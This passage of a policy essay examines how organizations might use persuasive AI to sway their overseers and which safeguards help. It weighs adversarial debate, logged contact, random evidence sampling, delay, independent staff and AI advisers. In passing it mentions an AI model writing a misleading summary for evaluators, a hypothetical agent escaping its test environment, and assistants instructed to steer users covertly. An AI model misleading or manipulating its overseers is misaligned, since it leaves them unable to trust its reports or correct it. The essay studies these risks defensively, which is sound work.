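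The averages for the single adviser combine two very different results. In the pooled sessions that Rahman and colleagues report, 84% of final judgments were correct when the adviser argued for the truth. When it argued for a falsehood, the share of correct judgments fell from about 61% beforehand to 37%. Among judges who were right at the start and heard a single adviser argue the wrong side, 49.3% were still right at the end.

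Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. In Carro and colleagues' sample, 61% of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those in which judges rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. It may therefore be worth asking overseers how confident they are, though Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident even after debates.

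Carro and colleagues also found that simple majority votes by people who had read a debate were correct 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% beforehand. Votes weighted by confidence were correct 65.3% of the time. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. These results support having each overseer write down her answers separately, but they don't support banning discussion, which did no detectable harm to these groups.

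An AI could not safely replace the overseers as judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell further. Panels of seven different AI judges became more accurate through discussion, apparently because their members were less inclined to give up a correct minority view.

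### Debates with an uneven match

Each study used one model for both sides, GPT-4o in the first and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second. The studies therefore show what an opponent can do when both sides have the same AI, but they do not test what happens when the organization has the stronger one.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested the effect of giving one side of a debate an advantage in rhetoric only. Each of 369 judges read an AI debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the same evidence and were told not to invent any. In most debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a common bias in human judgment. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

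The researchers kept only debates in which the slant swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary one-sided rhetoric may have less effect. But they wrote the slant to their own specification, and an AI trained to win debates might find better methods. Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the slanted side, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. An opponent who points out the slant might therefore reduce its effect.

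Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests that speaking first is an advantage, but the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the opposite bias, toward the second speaker. Having half of the board read one side's papers first, while the other half starts with the other side's, is an easy precaution against either bias.

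The judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations such as motive. Careful people may be more likely both to cite such evidence and to be right, so citing it may not have made the judges more accurate. Still, asking overseers to name the evidence for the decisive claim takes little effort.

Better AI may also reduce the natural advantage that true claims have over false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how well AI and humans persuade people of true and false answers. Being right helped the AI less than it helped the humans, which might mean that the advantage shrinks as persuaders improve. When people were unsure at the start, the AI was as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. Overseers of a new technology will often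 be unsure, so they should not assume that the truth will persuade them just because someone argues for it.

### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. They had access to the same classified intelligence as the agency's analysts. The experts worked in three panels. The one on Soviet intentions, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

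Team B fairly criticized the analysts for inferring Soviet aims mostly from weapons and for assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But its own conclusions were too alarming. It expected far more Backfire bombers than the Soviet Union built. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without anyone noticing.

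The panel's members were already known for their hawkish views, and no second panel argued that the CIA was too pessimistic. The Senate's intelligence committee later criticized this lack of balance. Participants recalled that in a face-to-face meeting, the senior outsiders overwhelmed the agency's junior analysts. Someone then leaked the findings to the press, where they were used as arguments in a political fight.

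Equal access to evidence did not prevent these errors. An opponent can be as biased as the organization, so a board also needs a way to check the opponent's claims. The request for evidence in the written answers should apply to both sides.

### The US surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may monitor suspected foreign agents. For decades its judges usually heard only from the government. Since 2015, the law has required them to appoint an outside adviser (an amicus curiae) when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find this inappropriate.

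The court's advisers, or amici, have sometimes influenced its decisions. In 2018 the court found the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications inadequate, partly for reasons the amici had given.

Routine applications got no such scrutiny. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The FBI had left out information that weakened its case, and there was no opposing lawyer to tell the judges. An amicus might have missed it too, because amici see what the court considers relevant and do not normally search the FBI's files.

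In AI oversight, it is risky to call the opponent only when a case looks new or important. An organization can then avoid opposition by describing its request as routine, and a misleading selection of facts is just as possible in a routine case.

### Special advocates in Britain

British courts face a related problem when the government relies on secret evidence, for example to deport someone on security grounds. Since 1997, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate has been able to see the evidence and argue for the person excluded from the hearing.

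Special advocates have persuaded courts to disclose more evidence and have challenged weak inferences from intelligence. But once an advocate has seen the secret material, he generally needs permission to discuss the case with the person he represents. He may read that the man met a suspect on a certain day and be unable to ask him where he was. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people subject to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Special advocates have complained that in practice they can hardly ever call their own experts.

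The opponent in an AI briefing could read every file and still fail, because a log may look alarming or harmless depending on how the engineers set up the test. The opponent must be able to question those engineers privately and show technical material to outside specialists with clearance.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A board could save money by telling one of its own members to argue against every proposal, but this may work less well than sincere dissent. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think more originally about the problem, while the devil's advocate tended to make them think of more reasons for the view they already held.

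Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2002. Groups usually preferred to read articles that supported their first choice. Real disagreement among the members reduced this tendency more than an assigned critic did, though the critic still helped somewhat.

One likely reason is that listeners discount objections from someone who has to object. The critic may also give up sooner when she does not believe her own objections. An opponent's office could therefore give each case to staff who have real doubts about it. If nobody on the staff has doubts, that is worth telling the board.

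### The risk of false doubt

An opponent who must always object can make a well-supported claim look uncertain. Tobacco companies did this for decades by disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and a 1969 industry memo included the line "Doubt is our product." The psychologist Derek Koehler reported in 2016 that readers who saw comments from experts on both sides of an issue underestimated how much experts agreed, even when he also told them how many experts were on each side.

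False doubt could mislead overseers in two ways. They might reject a safe and useful system because the opponent found something to say against it, or the organization might use its right of reply to cast doubt on good evidence of danger.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84% of the time when a lone adviser argued for the truth, but only 70% of the time after a debate. The results suggest that adding an opponent might lower accuracy by about 14 points when an organization's case is sound and raise it by about 33 points when the case is wrong. On these figures, and assuming that debate works equally well in both situations, an opponent improves accuracy on average unless the organization is right more than about 70% of the time.

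A competent organization may well be right more often than that, so this part of the objection is reasonable. But approving a dangerous system can be much worse than rejecting a safe one. If it is nine times as bad, the opponent is worth having unless the organization is right more than about 95% of the time. An organization also has more reason to make weak cases if it knows nobody will argue against them, so its record with an opponent would overstate how reliable it would be without one.

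A single adviser can also make people doubt correct judgments. Among judges with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study, a lone adviser turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for a debate. The debate also turned about 15% of judgments from wrong to right.

The board can reduce the damage further by requiring the opponent to say which claims it accepts, so that it cannot cast doubt on everything. It can also require both sides to put a probability on each disputed claim and later publish how often they were right. And it can treat "we found no serious objection" as successful work, so that the opponent does not have to invent an objection to justify its budget.

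### Conditions for a working briefing

The opponent needs the same access to evidence as the people who wrote the organization's case. A signed list of tests helps, but the organization may leave some off. The opponent should be able to compare the list with computing records and to interview staff without a manager present. If the organization refuses a request, the board should decide as if the missing item were unfavorable, so that the organization doesn't benefit from withholding it.

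The opponent also needs AI about as capable as the organization's, from a supplier that does not depend on the organization. The misleading summary that OpenAI's own model wrote for METR shows why the supplier matters. If the organization's best internal model is stronger than anything on the market, the board can hold both sides to short submissions and give the opponent more staff and time. The slowed AI in the experiments lost its lead only over very good debaters, so the opponent would still need excellent people.

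The duty to oppose should apply to every approval the organization requests, including routine ones. The opponent should have to search for the best objection and report honestly how good it is. Its staff need fixed terms and a budget that the organization and its political allies cannot cut after an unwelcome reply. They should also be barred from working for the organization for some years after they leave, since hoping for such a job gives them a reason to go easy on it.

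The last condition is that the opponent has enough time to reply. An AI can write a 2,000-page case overnight, but its opponent may need weeks to repeat the tests behind it. If the deadline is counted from the day the organization submits its case, the organization gains by handing over material late. Counting from the day the opponent receives the last item it requested, and keeping the system undeployed until the deadline, means that a late handover delays the organization's own deployment.

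## Contact rules, independent evidence and advisers

An adversarial briefing protects overseers when they are about to decide. In the months before, they read the organization's reports, talk to its staff and may use its AI, with no one presenting the opposing case. Other safeguards can restrict this contact, provide independent evidence and advice, or put time between a briefing and a vote. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on members of the public. The evidence on the others comes from factory audits, drug trials and legislatures.

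### Limits on contact

The argument's second premise is that overseers have to hear the organization, but they can do so without talking privately with its AI. An oversight body could require the organization to answer questions in writing, and keep every question and answer in a log open to all members and to the opponent. In experiments, a written message changed opinions less than a conversation with the same model did. The log would also show whether the organization had told different members different things, which is one way to win a majority.

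Logged attempts at persuasion might also harm the organization's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of campaign outreach on an issue they cared about. People found the outreach less acceptable, and trusted the organization behind it less, when its stated aim was to change their minds than when it only offered information. They also found it less acceptable and trusted the organization less when a chatbot, rather than a person, would do the talking. The result is only suggestive because they were judging imagined contact from a campaign. Still, an organization that needs its inspectors' trust has reason to avoid leaving a record of trying to persuade them.

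Written exchanges are slow, and an engineer may say less if he knows everyone will read his answer. Inspectors should therefore remain free to interview staff, with a note of each meeting in the log. The rule can still fail, because an official can recite what an AI wrote for him. A member of parliament may also consult a general-purpose chatbot that the organization sells, unless her office uses another company's model.

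Caps on length and speed address the first premise, that the organization's AI out-persuades people. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which slowed the AI, supports such caps only indirectly. The cap removed the AI's lead over coached champion debaters, but the slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, about 70% of what the unrestricted AI achieved. A cap therefore helps most when a good opponent answers under the same limits.

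*Just the Facts* limited the length of each message in a single chat, but an organization under that rule could send more messages. A useful cap would cover all the argument an organization submits for one decision. It should not cover evidence, because that would give the organization an excuse to leave out a failed test. The body making the decision could allow 20 pages of argument and require an indexed annex of raw records. Even 20 pages may be enough to persuade, since the AI in the study was not detectably less persuasive when it had to be brief.

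### Labels, warnings and training

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Such a label might weaken the fifth premise, that overseers cannot notice and correct for the organization's influence, but experiments suggest it does very little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

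Labels on live conversations did no better. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. Almost everyone in both groups had realized they were talking with an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label.

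Earlier findings on labels were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI. But an argument that people rate lower can still change their views just as much.

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced its effect far more than the label did. The effect fell to 6.3 points among participants who saw the instructions, and they argued back more.

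A general warning can also make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that an AI can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, without a significant loss of trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the AI would argue gave no detectable extra protection. The pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

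Warnings can also make people resist corrections. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows this most clearly, in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change that view, with instructions to remain truthful. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%, and a milder version reduced it by 23%. The share of people who gave up the mistaken view entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

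An overseer who discounts everything by a quarter has the same problem, because she still doesn't know that the organization withheld a fifth audit. A general warning should also have less effect on inspectors than it had on survey participants, because inspectors are already suspicious. They would learn more from the instructions the organization gave its AI. An oversight body could require the organization to file these instructions with every briefing and check them against the system's records, since the organization might otherwise file a harmless version.

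Training may prepare overseers better than a notice on a screen. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the psychologist William McGuire's 1961 idea that people who meet a weakened form of a misleading argument, and learn what is wrong with it, later resist stronger versions. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that this resistance also extends to arguments the training did not cover.

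In such training, inspectors could read a briefing made entirely of true findings, write down their verdict, and then open the full file to see what the briefing had left out. They would learn to ask how many tests the organization ran and which ones it did not report. How well this would work against a capable AI is unknown, and the habit may fade unless inspectors repeat the exercise.

### Evidence that the organization does not choose

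True statements alone can mislead overseers, as in the third premise, mainly because the organization chooses which ones they receive. Suppose it has 200 incident files, 10 of which record an AI agent's escape from its test environment. If the organization picks 20 files for the inspectors, it can leave out all 10. If the inspectors pick 20 at random, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one escape, and with 40 files the chance is 90%. If only one file is damaging, a random sample of 40 would miss it 80% of the time. Random sampling also requires a complete list of files, which inspectors can partly check against records of computer use.

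A 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues shows how much the reliability of evidence can depend on how the people who gather it are chosen, paid and checked. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

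Tests that overseers choose themselves are expensive because they require computing power and people who know how to look for sabotage. They also require access to the system, and the organization has to trust the overseers with its secrets. Even well-chosen tests leave room for argument about what the results mean.

Criteria fixed in advance reduce that room and weaken the fourth premise, that shifted beliefs change votes. Suppose a board decides in January to approve a system only if it sabotages fewer than 1 in 1,000 test tasks, and in June it sabotages 3 in 1,000. The organization's AI could argue that 3 is tolerable, that some of the cases were ambiguous and that human engineers do worse. All of that may be true, but the organization would have to ask the board openly to change its rule, and the board could require a larger majority for that.

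The criterion may turn out to be a bad one, especially when the technology changes between January and June, so the board needs a way to revise it. The organization might also train its system to pass a test it knows in advance, so the board can publish the standard and keep the test tasks secret.

A duty to disclose unfavorable results would make withholding them a violation, rather than an omission that overseers may not notice. Drug trials show that such a duty is weak without enforcement. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many trials to post results publicly, usually within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked more than 4,000 trials for a 2020 study and found that 41% had reported by the deadline and 64% had reported either on time or late. The law allows fines, but regulators had not imposed any by then.

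The duty to disclose also gives an organization a reason not to look for bad results. If it suspects that longer tasks would reveal sabotage, it can avoid disclosure by never running the test. A disclosure rule therefore works better alongside a list of required tests.

### Independent staff

Parliamentarians who cannot interpret test results need an adviser who can and who does not work for the organization. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for this reason. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Its reports usually set out policy options without recommending one, which made it harder for either party to dismiss them.

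The office could contradict powerful institutions. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to use weapons in space to defend the country from nuclear missiles. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon's missile defense office asked the OTA to withdraw the paper, and the OTA refused after outside experts reviewed it.

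In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for savings stopped funding the office, whose budget was about $22 million a year. Critics had also complained that its reports took too long, often more than a year. Its closure shows that legislators can abolish the staff who advise them. A treaty that fixed the budget of an assembly's technical office for several years would make that harder.

Other bodies do part of the same work. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress in confidence, and Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings that outside experts review. Their staff can explain what a claim means and which tests are missing. They can also help a member write her own, stricter rule, which weakens the AI organization's control over drafts. But they work largely from published material, so they are unlikely to discover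 a withheld audit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a legal right to their records. Staff who oversee an AI organization would need a similar right to its records.

### Rotation and delay

An inspector who deals with one organization for years may come to trust its staff and its AI on matters she cannot check. Rotating inspectors limits this. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns familiarity with a factory, not persuasion by an AI. American law requires a similar rotation in audits of company accounts, where the partner in charge has to change every five years.

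Rotation also takes away experience. A new inspector knows less about the site and depends more on explanations from the organization, whose AI can keep a record of every question her predecessors asked. Inspectorates can reduce the loss by replacing one member of a team at a time and keeping good notes. For a small inspectorate with few AI specialists, frequent rotation could do more harm than good.

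Delaying a vote gives persuasive effects time to fade. In the earlier example of a committee of nine, each of the five opponents had a 48% chance of switching right after talking with the AI. In the 2025 study in *Science*, about 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the same share of conversions lasted, each opponent's chance of voting with the organization would fall to about 19%.

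| Votes the organization needs to win over | Chance if members vote at once | Chance after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 65% |
| 3 | 46% | 5% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that delay works best with a high threshold. Delay also works only if the organization can't repeat its briefing in the meantime, so the month has to be free of contact. Members should not announce their positions before the month ends, since a public position is hard to reverse.

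People also forget good arguments, including the opponent's, so delay alone doesn't favor whoever was right. Members should reread the evidence from both sides before they vote. Like a high threshold, a delay should apply only to approvals, and the system should stay undeployed in the meantime.

### AI advisers for overseers

An AI adviser could read the organization's records, explain technical claims and suggest questions. It would help overseers notice what a briefing left out, provided it did not steer them itself.

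Some evidence suggests that ordinary models influence people in a reasonable direction when the models aren't told to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with AI to deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. In the study, 4,088 people either discussed proposals with one of six models or chatted about travel as a control. The 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls. On average, the opinions of people who discussed the proposals moved in similar directions to those in the polls, while opinions in the control group did not.

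More than half of the proposals concerned AI chatbots, in which the models' makers have an interest, and the pattern held for those proposals too. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the AI conversations did not. Agreement with a deliberative poll also does not prove that a view is correct. The study shows that six popular models had a broadly acceptable influence on the public when they were not instructed to persuade, but a supplier can change a model's instructions at any time.

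Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how AI assistants affect whether people choose sponsored products. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was 26.8% when an AI assistant put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the assistant was instructed to promote them.

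Only 22.3% of people who used the promoting assistant reported any bias, even though it had no orders to hide what it was doing. With a clear warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the share who chose one fell to 55.5%, a drop that could have been due to chance. When the assistant did have orders to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported bias.

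An inspector who asks an adviser which of 60,000 pages to read first has too many to examine herself, like a reader choosing a novel from a large catalog. The adviser could steer her toward the harmless pages by accurately describing what they contain. Choosing a novel is a low-stakes matter of taste, though, and an inspector has better reasons to check a recommendation.

Equal access to good models would not remove this danger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a contest rely on the same few suppliers, power may pass to those suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue. Overseers, like the opponent in a briefing, therefore need AI from an independent supplier, preferably a model they run on their own computers. This costs money and may mean using a weaker model.

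Overseers can also test an adviser for bias. For example, they could plant a serious failure in a set of files and check whether the adviser reports it as often when the files carry its own supplier's name as when they carry a rival's. A second adviser from another company provides a further but limited check. Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models changed people's views in strikingly similar ways, so two advisers may well miss the same problems.

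### Duties on the developer

AI companies have their own policies on persuasion, which could weaken the first premise if they restrained the most persuasive models. But the policies mostly concern misuse by customers and outsiders, rather than an organization using its own model on its overseers.

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, listed persuasion among four categories of risk that the company would track. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reduced the list to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the risk of persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

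Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excused OpenAI from acting itself.

OpenAI later brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The older framework is still the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks.

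Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added the risk to its main framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models whose powers of manipulation someone could misuse. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the concern is misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts." Google DeepMind (2026) has since tested models on human participants, with and without explicitly instructing the models to steer the participants, and describes the threshold as exploratory.

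Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a misuse threshold, including the one for manipulation, must have safeguards on its use only if it is deployed externally. Models that can automate AI research must also have them for high-risk internal use. Nothing suggests that Google wants to use a manipulative model on its own overseers. But if its staff used an internal model to write briefings for inspectors, this part of the framework would not require safeguards against manipulation.

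Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy mainly around dangers other than persuasion, such as help with biological weapons. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it told the model not to palter, which means creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. But this standard applies to what Claude sincerely asserts, not to persuasive essays that users request, so it might not cover a briefing that an official orders as advocacy.

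The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, comes closest to addressing AI manipulation of overseers. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and it mentions both high-stakes decision-makers and large populations as possible targets. Signing the code is voluntary, and the law behind it applies to models on the EU market, so that law might not cover a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

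A treaty or statute that sets up the overseers could fill these gaps. It could require the organization to apply the same safeguards it uses for released models to any internal model whose output reaches an overseer. It could also forbid the organization to train a model on how overseers react, for example on which briefings ended an inquiry. Inspectors could check the organization's records for such training, but they would find it only if the records were complete.

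### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | Evidence | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written and logged contact, no private AI conversations | Overseers must listen | Conversations persuade more than single messages | Slower, less frank answers | Officials recite AI-written arguments |
| Caps on length and speed | AI out-persuades people | Indirect: the slowed AI still matched coached champions | Less explanation | No good opponent, or argument hidden in annexes |
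| AI labels | Overseers cannot correct | No detectable effect in two experiments | Very low | Readers already know |
| Warnings and disclosed instructions | Overseers cannot correct | Cut persuasion by a quarter to a half in several experiments, but not in all | Overseers also discount true findings | Missing facts stay missing |
| Tests and files that overseers choose | True statements suffice | Strong results in Indian pollution audits | Access, experts, computing power | Incomplete lists, rare incidents |
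| Criteria fixed in advance | Shifted beliefs change votes | Mainly reasoning | Criteria become outdated | The board gives way, or the system learns the test |
| Duty to disclose bad results | True statements suffice | Poor compliance in drug trials | Paperwork, exposed secrets | No penalties, or tests never run |
| Independent staff | Overseers cannot correct | History of the OTA | Salaries, slow reports | Legislators cut the budget, or staff lack access |
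| Rotation of inspectors | Overseers cannot correct | Correlation in factory audits | Lost experience | Newcomers depend more on the organization |
| Delay before votes | Shifted beliefs change votes | Effects fade over months | Later approval of safe systems | Repeated briefings |
| AI advisers for overseers | Overseers cannot correct | Uninstructed models did well, steered ones misled | Computing, security, perhaps a weaker model | The supplier steers the adviser |
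| Developers' own policies | AI out-persuades people | Written commitments, little evidence of effect | Testing | Internal use falls outside the rules |
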